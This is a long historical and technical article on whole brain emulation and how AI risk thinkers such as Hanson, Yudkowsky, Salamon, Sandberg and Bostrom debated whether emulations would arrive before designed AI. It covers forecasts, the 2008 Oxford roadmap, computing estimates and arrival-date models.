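# The decline of whole brain emulation as a favored path among AI risk thinkers

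## Whole brain emulation and the three claims made for it

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed technology for making a working copy of a particular brain in software. Nobody has yet done this for a human, or even for a mouse. From the 1990s to the mid-2010s, several of the people who worried most about machine superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) took the idea seriously. Some expected emulations to arrive before anyone learned to design an AI of human ability. Others were less sure of that but hoped for it, because a copied human seemed less alien, and so less dangerous, than a mind designed by engineers. Both views have since lost much of their support.

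Much of the argument took place within a small circle. Eliezer Yudkowsky cofounded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its chief goal, according to the magazine Reason (2007), was to make sure that smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to people. At the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center at Oxford University, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues studied technologies that could transform or end human life. Staff of both institutes and many others argued about these matters publicly on the discussion website LessWrong.

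### What counts as an emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), FHI's technical roadmap, describes a plan to record the structure of one particular brain in fine detail and build from the record a program that behaves much as that brain would have. A person who runs on a computer in this way is called an upload, or an "em", Robin Hanson's word.

The roadmap separates emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does as seen from outside, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes. Suppose a system has an internal state *x*(*t*), receives an input *I*, and gives an output *O*, according to the rules

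*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

Here *f* determines the next state and *g* the output. A second system, with state *X* and rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, up to a one-to-one relabeling of the states. Taken strictly, this standard would probably rule out brains, since they are very likely chaotic, and tiny initial differences would grow until the copy and the original diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

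*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model trained on somebody's diary as an example of a simulation. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

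*De novo AI* is AI that people design or train rather than copy from a brain. Large language models are the obvious example today. Engineers choose an architecture and train it on text, and the resulting model can finish a sentence as a person would without working the way a human brain does. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares this to airplanes, which fly with jet engines and metal frames instead of feathers and flapping wings.

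*Neuromorphic AI* falls in between. It borrows working principles from the brain but doesn't copy any person's mind. For example, if neuroscientists worked out the exact rule by which connections in the cortex change as an animal learns, engineers could use it to train a new network from scratch. That network would have no person's memories, upbringing or attachments. The border with de novo AI is blurry, since language models also use artificial neurons that descend from simplified models of real ones. People in this debate worried about the clearer case, in which detailed brain research supplies ideas that AI designers lack.

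### Scanning, neuron models and computing power

An emulation needs a scan of the brain, models of how neurons compute and change, and a computer powerful enough to run it.

Scanning a brain at the necessary resolution currently destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometers thick, and image each slice under an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The map lacks many properties of those neurons and connections because, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, electron microscopy reveals very little about the molecules that determine how strongly a connection acts or how readily a neuron fires.

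Emulating a brain also requires equations for how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs, and for how synapses, the junctions between neurons, strengthen or weaken with experience. An emulation with fixed synapses would have trouble learning anything lasting. The simplest neuron models add up incoming signals and fire at a threshold, while more elaborate ones track the ion channels in the cell membrane. Both kinds contain quantities that vary from cell to cell, which researchers must estimate from the scan or from recordings of living neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues treat such recording as a separate core capability, because nobody can yet reliably work out what a neuron does from its structure alone.

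Raw computing speed is no longer the tightest limit on brain emulation. The same group estimates that running a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take around 0.1 petaflops (a hundred trillion arithmetic operations a second), which a single recent graphics chip can deliver. The model would also need one to two terabytes of memory, but that chip holds only 288 gigabytes. A human emulation would also need a simulated body and probably a simulated environment.

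The inputs to emulation have advanced at different rates. Researchers now have complete connectomes of adult fruit flies, but the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. Recording technology captures about 100 times as many neurons as it did 25 years ago, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Still, no one has simultaneously recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at single-neuron resolution. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, an early talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute named computational neuroscience, the source of the neuron models, as the most likely bottleneck.

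### Why copying looked easier than designing

Human brains already produce intelligence, so a sufficiently good copy should too, even if the people who made it could not explain how. This was the great attraction of emulation when nobody knew how to design a mind. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994), who had spent nine years in AI research, compared emulation to moving old software to a new machine. A programmer can rewrite the program from scratch, which requires knowing what every part is for, or "port" it by translating it line by line, which requires understanding only the programming language. For a brain, the language would be the behavior of small units such as cells and synapses. If designing intelligence proved to be one of the hardest tasks people had ever attempted, computers might match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them to think, and porting would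 then be quicker.

Sandberg and Bostrom made the same point in neuroscientific terms. On their account, an emulation needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules for how those parts change from moment to moment. Its builders don't need to know why a patch of cortex is organized as it is. For example, if the brain binds an object's color and shape into one percept through synchronized oscillations, a programmer who had never heard of that theory would still get the oscillations, provided the model neurons behaved correctly. Emulation also seemed to have a well-defined goal that researchers could approach by extending existing technology, whereas AI, they wrote, had no clear measure of how far off success was.

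The argument rests on an unconfirmed assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. There must be a level of detail, somewhere between atoms and the whole brain, below which simplified rules work as well as the full physics. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. They also concede that emulation would in practice require some understanding of brain function, since researchers need theories to decide which data matter and to test whether a trial emulation is working.

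Popular versions sometimes dropped these qualifications. According to LessWrong's reference page *Whole Brain Emulation*, some people saw emulation as an easy way to build intelligent computers, requiring only much faster processors and much sharper scans. That version leaves out the neuron models, which Salamon expected to be the bottleneck.

### Forecast, safety and policy

People who spoke well of emulation often defended different claims. The *forecast claim* is that emulation will arrive before human-level de novo AI. The *safety claim* is that the world would be safer if it did. The *policy claim* is that people worried about AI risk should therefore speed up emulation research. These claims are easy to conflate, and in much of the later history people accepted one while rejecting another.

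Hanson's essay makes only the forecast claim. He thought it rather likely that uploads would come first. He also urged technologists to hurry them along, but this differs from the policy claim because his reasons had nothing to do with the dangers of AI. He argued that the longer uploading took to arrive, the cheaper and faster computers would be by then, which would make the change more sudden and give the first few people to upload a larger advantage over everyone else. He didn't present uploads as a way of keeping human values safe, and he expected competition among copies to reshape those values quickly.

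Salamon leaned toward the safety claim without committing to the forecast. She said in her talk that emulations would be better understood than AIs, since they would start out with human values and society could prepare for them using what it already knows about people. But she thought emulated researchers could go on to build de novo AI, probably faster than biological researchers, so the world would still face a *second transition*, the later arrival of de novo superintelligence. The safety claim is therefore about the odds across both transitions, and someone who trusts emulations completely might still reject it for fear of what they would build.

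The policy claim needs a further step. It is an application of *differential technological development*, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so as to change the order in which they arrive. The trouble is that the inputs to emulation have other uses. Salamon pointed out that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would all speed up brain-like AI as well. Help of this kind, which emulation research gives to de novo or neuromorphic AI before any emulation exists, is called *spillover*, and it can turn a sincere believer in the safety claim against the policy claim. Some invented figures show how:

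| What arrives first | Chance that things go well | Chance of arriving first, without extra funding | Chance of arriving first, with extra funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| Neuromorphic AI | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| De novo AI | 30% | 80% | 60% |

In this example, emulation is by far the best starting point, and funding makes it one and a half times as likely to come first. But the overall chance of a good outcome falls from 31 percent to 29.5 percent, because the funding raises the chance that neuromorphic AI comes first by even more. If there were less spillover, so that funding left neuromorphic AI at 15 percent and de novo AI at 70 percent, the overall chance would rise slightly, to 31.5 percent. The result depends on quantities that are very hard to estimate, and Salamon herself said only that accelerating emulation research was worth investigating.

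The table also shows that the policy claim does not depend on the forecast. Every column gives emulation a low chance of coming first, but a person who believed the more favorable figures would still have a reason to fund it. Someone certain that emulation would come first would have less reason to fund faster development, since the order of arrival would not need changing.

### A leading candidate without a consensus

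By the late 2000s, emulation was one of the two or three routes to human-level AI that people in this circle discussed most. The Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, a report on the Singularity Institute's annual conference, sorted the talks on when and how AI would arrive into two main pathways. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel favored building it synthetically, while Anders Sandberg, David Chalmers and Ray Kurzweil favored emulating the brain. Supporters of emulation made different cases for it. Kurzweil argued, as the report summarized it, that brain science would reveal how the brain works by the time computers were fast enough. For Hanson, the main appeal of copying the brain was that it didn't require most of that knowledge.

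Support for the safety claim was broader. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 summit. The vast majority thought that emulation would allow a safer transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a human. The poll is weak evidence of wider opinion because the participants had chosen to attend a workshop at a conference on the singularity. It also concerned safety, so it doesn't show what they expected to happen first.

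People outside the circle, and some close to it, doubted the forecast from the start. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Hanson thanked for comments on his essay, wrote in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) that directly imitating nervous systems was very slow work, partly because examining working brains is so tedious. He said new instruments might change that, but he expected a different approach to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems. Hanson noted that his own premise, that AI would prove extremely hard, was an impression from his years in the field and that many AI researchers disagreed.

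## Hanson, Yudkowsky and the question of whether uploads or AI would come first

### Hanson's world of cheap copies

The forecast in Hanson's 1994 essay depended on AI being difficult and on a scientific assumption about the brain. Copying a brain into a computer would work only if its small units had few internal states and affected one another in simple ways, so that good enough models of each kind of unit would together act like the original. Hanson was confident that such models exist, because ordinary physics is local and finite and because small disturbances don't stop a brain from working, but he allowed that they might be hard to find.

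Most of the essay is about what would happen next, which depends mainly on uploads being cheap to copy. A copy of an uploaded lawyer could start work at once, without the childhood and long training a human lawyer needs. Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. When somebody offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living on a lawyer's wages, even after repaying a loan for its hardware. She has reason to keep agreeing while wages stay above that minimum. Other lawyers may turn such offers down, but if a few accept and can't conspire to keep wages up, their copies bid the wage down to roughly the lowest that any one of them will accept. A large share of all contract lawyers end up as copies of the person willing to work for that wage.

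Total wealth can still rise, because the number of workers may grow faster than the wage falls. In an invented example, a thousand lawyers earning $100,000 each make $100 million, while fifty thousand copies earning $5,000 each make $250 million. People who had only their labor to sell would lose. Those who owned shares, land or loans to uploads could stop working and grow richer, so Hanson advised his readers to diversify their assets. If voters demanded help for the losers, he thought politicians should tax uploads and hand over the proceeds rather than ban copies.

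The bioethicist James Hughes called this scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia", and he and Hanson argued about it by email (Hanson and Hughes 2006). Hanson replied that he had been trying to forecast what would happen and had said little about what people should want. He also corrected Hughes on the economics, saying that uploads would put people out of work by costing much less, even if they were no more capable. He expected a sharp transition because an upload of ordinary ability would already be worth a lot of money, so investment would pour in as soon as the technology worked.

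Hanson wrote that the era of uploads would end when somebody built human-level AI at a competitive cost, or learned enough about brains to modify them substantially. He found it particularly hard to project beyond that point, so he did not analyze this second transition.

### The early case for designed AI

Moravec was well known for describing how a person might be uploaded, but he didn't expect machine intelligence to arrive that way. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) was already as doubtful about directly imitating nervous systems as he would be in 1995. Conventional AI had imitated some rational thought, which he considered about a millionth of the problem. He favored robotics, where engineers could add abilities a few at a time, roughly as evolution had added them to animals. He predicted that robots would have the competence of reptiles in the 2000s, learn like mammals in the 2010s,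 model their surroundings like primates in the 2020s and reason like humans in the 2030s. He expected biology to help by supplying some of the answers, which he called peeks at the "back of the book".

Moravec and Hanson largely agreed about hardware. Moravec estimated from the circuitry of the retina that emulating a whole brain would take ten trillion arithmetic operations a second. Hanson's illustrations assumed a hundred times as many, but Moravec also estimated that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, a rate that would close the gap in about thirteen years. They disagreed mainly about software. Hanson thought it might lag far behind the hardware, while Moravec expected robot software to keep pace.

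Yudkowsky was even more confident that designed AI would come first. In *Re: Interesting Pieces of the Future* (1999), a message to a mailing list, he called uploading "an order of magnitude more difficult than writing a mind from scratch". A month later, in *Re: IA vs. AI* (1999), he predicted that nanotechnology would become possible in 2015, AI beyond the human level in 2020 and uploading in 2040, and that the average person would be able to afford uploading twenty years after that. He assumed that research would continue at its current rate and that no superintelligence would speed it up.

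Yudkowsky explained in a later message that the 2040 date came from Ralph Merkle's report on the large-scale analysis of neural structures. Hanson had cited the same report in 1994 to support the feasibility of taking a brain apart and modeling it. The two men therefore relied on the same evidence about emulation but disagreed about how hard AI would be, and neither had much evidence about that. Hanson had his nine years in the field, while Yudkowsky had a strong conviction, on which he said he would stake an arm, and a high opinion of Eurisko, a Douglas Lenat program that had shown promise in areas from game-playing to circuit design. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he called Eurisko the best existing example of a "seed AI", meaning an AI that can improve its own design. It was the only past attempt at a whole artificial mind that he thought worth counting.

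Yudkowsky also believed that a war fought with nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, and that only a smarter-than-human intelligence could reliably prevent it. His plan therefore called for a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He stressed that this was a deadline and not a prediction of success. Uploading was useless on that schedule even if it was safe, because it would arrive decades after the weapons.

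Yudkowsky didn't think uploading was safe, either. His opponent in the mailing-list argument, who wrote as den Otter, wanted a group of people to upload themselves simultaneously so that nobody would have to trust a machine. Yudkowsky answered that he would trust an AI over an upload, and even over himself. He argued that human minds are messy and did not evolve to survive changes to their architecture, so an upload who tried to become superintelligent would run a far higher risk of destructive insanity than a cleanly designed AI would. He rejected both the forecast claim and the safety claim. He didn't want to stop anyone from working on uploads, provided they didn't slow down other research so that uploads could come first.

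Yudkowsky's views in these messages differ from his later views on AI risk. At the time, he put the chance that superintelligences would be benevolent at 50 percent and said that his first allegiance was not to humanity. He has since disavowed everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, and by 2009 he too hoped that uploads would come first. But the preference for designed AI lasted longer than some of the reasons for it. The Singularity Institute began in 2000 as an organization for building a seed AI, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) set out design features meant to make such a system benevolent. Even in 1999, he distinguished enhancing the living human brain from uploading, describing himself as "real big" on the first and "not an uploader". This distinction matters again in his present support for human enhancement.

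### Emulation in the 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky later shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, and debated there from June to December 2008. After a second debate, held live, Hanson (2011) described the question in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* as whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. Yudkowsky argued that they would and Hanson that they wouldn't. MIRI afterwards published their posts as a book, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller.

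Whether uploads or AI would come first was a side issue in this debate, but emulation was Hanson's main example. His post *Emulations Go Foom* of 22 November 2008 ("foom" was slang for a sudden leap in machine intelligence) described the takeoff he considered most likely, according to LessWrong's rerun of the post. In this scenario, emulations transform the economy very fast, but Hanson saw nothing in the technology that favored a single winner more than other inventions that displace their competitors by being cheaper.

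Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models were full of opaque agents much like people, more numerous and cheaper to make but no faster or smarter. He thought this left out the most important point about machine intelligence, that a mind able to improve its own design might become far more capable than everyone else.

Hanson later answered half of this objection and accepted the other half. In a talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he allowed for emulations running at up to ten million times human speed. But he confined himself to an early era in which nobody could merge two emulations or extract a useful piece of one, so everyone had to treat each mind as a black box. He also said he would not discuss feasibility or timing. The black-box assumption suits emulations much better than designed AI, because people may copy a brain with little idea how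 it works, while an AI's designers, or the AI itself, can alter its program. The order of arrival therefore mattered to the larger debate, since Hanson's economics had a much better chance of describing the future if emulations came first.

Yudkowsky attacked the forecast with an argument from the history of engineering. He asked Hanson for cases in which people had first reproduced some useful ability of living things by copying its low-level biology, without understanding why the result worked. He thought somebody might find one example, but three, or a single major one, would have surprised him. Cars don't reproduce the biochemistry of horses, nor does sonar reproduce that of bats. In 1880 a futurist might have found it easier to imagine a mechanical bird than an airplane, because birds were familiar and aerodynamics was not. Yudkowsky believed that emulation likewise looked easier than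 AI because people could picture the steps of copying a brain but not an insight that nobody had yet had. He concluded only that AI wouldn't arrive first through emulation, not how soon it would arrive.

The argument has some force, but flight may be a misleading comparison, because a few principles are enough to design a wing. If there is no similarly compact theory of intelligence, copying a working brain becomes more attractive. Yudkowsky assumed that engineers would understand intelligence before they reproduced it. Deep learning has fitted his picture little better than Hanson's, since engineers trained capable systems without a full theory of intelligence or a copied brain.

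### Asking the experts how far AI had come

In 2012 Hanson began looking for evidence beyond his own experience that AI was very hard. For *AI Progress Estimate*, he asked people with about twenty years in some branch of AI what fraction of the distance to human ability their field had covered in that time, and whether progress had been speeding up. He wanted them to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because it is easy in hindsight to redefine a field around its successes.

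Hanson's own answer was 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration, for the probability-based methods he knew best. A few veterans at the same conference roughly agreed. Hanson kept collecting answers at conferences and private meetings until 2017, and the table shows eight of them. The last column gives the time the rest of the distance would take at a constant pace. A field that covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years would need another 20 × (1 − *f*)/*f* years.

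| Expert | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
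| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years | 180 |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | None |

Hanson concluded in 2012 that, at current rates, human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps a great many centuries. That conclusion follows from the typical answer of 5 to 10 percent if the pace stays constant.

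The extrapolation is questionable, partly because the experts don't seem to have been measuring the same thing. Faltings and Kautz both thought that computers had reached human level twenty years earlier in constraint satisfaction, the task of finding values that meet a set of conditions. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, thought her field had covered a tenth of the distance and was slowing down. If specialists in neighboring subjects can differ this much, "the distance to human ability" is a poor unit of measurement. It is also unclear how to combine the fields. If human-level AI requires all of them, it would arrive only when the slowest field reached human level, which would be thousands of years away. But the separate estimates are of little use if one general method can solve many of the fields' problems together.

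The assumption of a constant pace matters even more. If a field has covered 5 percent of the distance in twenty years, but its rate of progress doubles every decade, it will cover the remaining 95 percent in about 39 years, instead of the 380 it would take at a constant pace. Hanson's respondents could not rule this out. Those he asked in 2012 reported no acceleration, but several of the later ones did. In 2015 David Kelley, an expert in big data, had seen it only in the previous two or three years, and in 2016 Kautz and the roboticist Jeff Legault both dated it to the previous five, which is too recent to show up in a twenty-year average.

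The choice of experts also made a large difference. In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of human-level AI (HLAI), applied the same constant-pace method to a 2016 survey of AI experts. The method gave a forecast of 36 years using all the responses, but 142 years using only respondents who had spent at least twenty years in their subfield. Hanson's decision to ask veterans therefore accounts for part of his long forecast. Asking veterans made sense because they had watched the whole period they were judging, but it gave little weight to newer areas. Answers from respondents who judged deep learning or machine learning as a whole implied only 32 years. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents thought progress was accelerating, compared with 44 percent of those who answered that question for Hanson.

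### *The Age of Em* and its timetable

Hanson, by then a professor of economics, expanded his 1994 scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). The blogger Scott Alexander admired the book but rejected its forecast in *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016). According to Alexander, Hanson thought emulation would be ready in roughly a century, while AI would take 400 years or more. Hanson extrapolated the AI estimate from answers to his survey. If AI advances 5 percent of the way every twenty years, the whole distance takes 400 years.

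Hanson was less confident in the book's claims than its detail suggests. He expected his analysis to be usefully informative about at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10 percent if one didn't take them for granted. If the analysis is worthless when the assumptions fail, the two figures imply about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold. That is fairly high for a picture of the far future, but too low to mean that he expected ems to come first.

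He also expected the age of em to be short. The economy might double every month, week or even day, and after a year or two of ordinary time something, possibly superintelligent AI, would end it. This can be consistent with the 400-year estimate, because researchers who think a thousand times faster than humans would get through 400 years of thought in about five months, although physical experiments might slow them down. So even if Hanson was right about the order, biological humans could face the second transition within a couple of years of the first.

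Alexander's main objection was that Hanson had applied different standards to the two technologies. Surveys of AI researchers generally put human-level AI less than fifty years away, but Hanson set them aside in favor of his own informal conversations. For emulation, he relied on a few hopeful articles by futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, had not asked any neuroscientists for a date. Hanson had said during the 2008 debate that most brain researchers he met thought emulation feasible within a century. But this was an impression from casual encounters, and he had not asked them how much of the distance their field had covered, as he had asked AI researchers.

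The unequal standards would matter less if the AI estimate were sound. If AI were 400 years away, emulation could take three times as long as Hanson expected and still arrive first. But the full 2016 survey implied that AI was 36 years away, in which case emulation would arrive more than sixty years after AI even if Hanson's date for it were exactly right. Hanson's forecast that emulation would come first therefore depended almost entirely on slow progress in AI.

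Hanson addressed the objection that a richer world would speed up AI by spending more on it. He argued that increases in research funding usually bring much smaller increases in progress. Alexander looked up the study Hanson cited and found that it covered only the effect of government spending on agricultural research on crop productivity. It did not cover other fields or privately funded research, which Alexander thought usually had much larger effects. The study is therefore weak support for extending a twenty-year average across four centuries, though its limits don't show that research has no diminishing returns.

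Alexander also repeated the argument from engineering history that people built cars without imitating muscle and power plants without imitating metabolism. He called this "a very Hansonian counterargument", since Hanson liked to judge a case by the record of similar ones. He added that emulation researchers were still struggling to make a simulated worm wriggle while AI programs were beating chess grandmasters.

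Another objection was that even if ems came first, they would become effectively inhuman. Hanson's ems fall in love, form clans and take vacations, but he allowed that employers might make small adjustments to their minds, such as suppressing sexual desire. Alexander thought competition would push this much further, with simulated stimulants that kept workers' attention from ever drifting and direct control of the brain's reward centers. He expected almost no interesting difference between an economy of such ems and one run by machines that had never been people. He was criticizing the book's picture of daily life, but his argument also counts against the safety claim, which depends on emulations keeping the values of the people they were copied from.

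The criticism did not quickly change Hanson's mind about AI. In 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He also thought progress was unlikely to be uneven enough for such AI to arrive without much warning, and he expected people to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late to act.

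## The Oxford roadmap of 2008

In the 1990s, Hanson and Yudkowsky both relied on a report by Ralph Merkle to judge how hard it would be to copy a brain. FHI wanted a more thorough answer, so in May 2007 it brought Merkle, Hanson and about a dozen other people to Oxford for two days to discuss what would have to happen before emulation became feasible. The group included specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning and nanotechnology. They left economics, ethics and the philosophy of mind for later meetings. Sandberg and Bostrom then combined an earlier paper with the participants' additions to produce the roadmap.

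Sandberg and Bostrom worried that a technology existing only in theory invites claims that nobody can test. They borrowed a remedy from Nick Szabo, who held that anyone proposing such a technology should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would check them. Hanson had assumed in 1994 that the brain's small units are simple enough to model. The roadmap splits this assumption into narrower questions, such as how fine a scan must be and whether a picture of a synapse reveals what the synapse does. It also sets milestones from single cells through worms, insects and mice to humans. For example, researchers could train a snail or an insect before scanning it, then check whether the emulation had kept the training.

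### Eleven levels of detail

The resources an emulation needs depend above all on how much detail the model must include. The roadmap uses a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one John Fiala introduced at the workshop. A level 1 model represents thought as high-level modules, much as classic AI programs did. Level 4 is a spiking neural network, which tracks when each neuron fires and the state of each connection. Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into about ten thousand compartments and tracks the voltages, ion channels and ion concentrations in each. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the chemicals involved in metabolism. The remaining levels add proteins, then individual molecules, and finally quantum effects.

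At more detailed levels of the scale, a modeler needs less understanding and more computing power. Physicists know the mechanics of molecules well, so a level 10 model would need few new ideas, but it would need an extremely large computer. A level 1 model might run on a modest machine, but only if somebody had worked out how the mind is organized, which is the problem emulation was supposed to avoid.

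In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus seemed to be that levels 4 to 6 would suffice. Two participants were more optimistic about less detailed models, while two others thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what makes one brain different from another, but that a full emulation would probably need level 6 or deeper. The poll is weak evidence, because the participants were a small invited group, several of them already working toward uploading, and no experiment had settled the question. Even within the consensus range, the computing power required is very uncertain, since the roadmap estimates that level 6 needs ten million times as much as level 4.

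The answer also depends on what counts as success. Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on reproducing an individual brain, by which they meant an emulation that behaves more like the original than like any other brain and keeps most of its memories and skills. They listed higher standards but did not examine them. One was that the emulation could do a normal human job, which Hanson's economics required. Others were that it would be conscious and that it would be the same person as the original.

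### Scanning and interpreting a brain

The participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would require a scan at a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometers. At that resolution, a brain of 1.4 liters contains about 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels). An electron microscope of the time could record roughly a million voxels a second, so a single instrument would have needed about 35 million years to scan it.

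The roadmap closes this gap by multiplying three savings in imaging time, an expensive approach that requires no new physics. Only a tenth of the tissue might need imaging at full resolution, because a lower resolution could be enough for the insides of cell bodies and the long bundles of fibers. Chip manufacturers were developing instruments with many electron beams, and a microscope with a thousand beams seemed achievable within ten years. A project could then buy a thousand of these microscopes and finish the imaging in less than four years. Cutting the slices would take another thousand machines three and a half years, with each working ten times faster than the existing prototype.

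Interpreting the images was harder. Tracing cell membranes by hand took one to two hours per cubic micrometer, which comes to well over a hundred billion years of work for a whole brain. The tracing had to be automated, and progress was slow. Muehlhauser (2014), who then ran MIRI, interviewed the workshop participant Kenneth Hayworth in *Ken Hayworth on brain emulation prospects*. Hayworth said that the lack of automatic tracing was holding back the whole field of connectome mapping. Every published study still relied on many people to correct the software's mistakes.

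Even a perfect tracing would not show how strongly each synapse acts. Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating such quantities from images the hardest and least understood issue. Electron micrographs do show some properties, usually including whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target. But many synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor needed for normal transmission, and these look just like active ones. A project might get around this by staining the same slices for particular molecules before imaging them with the electron microscope, a technique that was then new.

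Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who had proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000 and attended the workshop, thought this problem deserved far more attention. In another interview, *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (Muehlhauser 2014), he said that those involved largely agreed the document "did not constitute a 'roadmap'", because it lacked a worked-out plan showing that emulation was possible and feasible. The document concentrated on the brain's structure and neglected what engineers call system identification, which means treating a piece of brain as a black box, recording its input and output signals, and fitting a function that maps one to the other. The recordings have to come from living tissue, so a scan of a dead brain cannot replace them. Koene still expected emulation to work, but his objection implies that scanning, the best-specified part of the plan, may not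 have been the most important.

### Memory, computing power and dates

For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much memory and computing power a human emulation would need to run at normal speed. They then projected when $1 million would buy that much computing power, assuming prices kept falling at the historical rate. They made one projection for ordinary computers and another for supercomputers, which had been improving faster.

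| Level | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10,000 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolism | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 100 million | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10. Single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

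The level 5 figure is the product of three rough estimates: 10¹⁵ compartments (10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ compartments each), 1,000 operations per compartment per time step, and 10,000 steps per second. This gives 10²² operations per second. Level 4 has 10¹⁵ connections, each needing ten operations per step, and runs at 1,000 steps per second. That should give 10¹⁹, so the table's 10¹⁸ looks like a mistake.

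In the table, moving from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the computing power required by 10,000, or four factors of ten. Ordinary computers gained a factor of ten per dollar every 6.4 years, so the move adds about 26 years and shifts the date from 2042 to 2068. Supercomputers gained a factor of ten every 3.7 years, so the same move adds only about 15 years and shifts the date from 2019 to 2033, after rounding. The memory requirement hardly changes. Because prices fall exponentially, a huge error in the estimate of the brain's complexity delays the date by only a decade or two, which makes the dates look much more certain than the neuroscience behind them.

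The supercomputer dates also seem too early. They start from Roadrunner, which reached 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008. The column is supposed to describe a $1 million computer, but the roadmap elsewhere puts Roadrunner's price at about $100 million. The roadmap's formula for supercomputer prices gives dates of about 2026 for level 4 and 2041 for level 5.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if electrophysiological models are enough. This still holds after the correction. On the slower projection, it also holds for a project that spends $1 billion, since they calculated that spending this much would bring the date forward by 19 years, to 2049. But their conclusion concerns only the hardware. They named raw computing power and money for large scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold emulation back, although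 they had described estimating synaptic properties as the hardest problem. Salamon's later view that computational neuroscience was the likely bottleneck fits their technical chapters better than their own conclusion does.

### Sandberg's model of arrival dates

Sandberg later tried to include the other requirements. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) treated the arrival of emulation as the moment when the last of several conditions is met. Somebody must have enough computing power and a budget to pay for it, a way to scan a human brain at the necessary resolution, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats the process many times to see how the results spread out. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, each in the following way:

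1. The program picks a level of detail, centered on electrophysiology and usually within about one level of it, and looks up the computing power needed.
2. It picks a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. It draws a random sample of historical data on computing, fits an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens out, and finds the year when the budget buys enough power.
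4. It picks a year within the next 30 for serious scanning research to begin, and a duration for that research that averages about ten years.
5. It picks a duration for the neuroscience from a much wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 30 years, counted from the same starting year.
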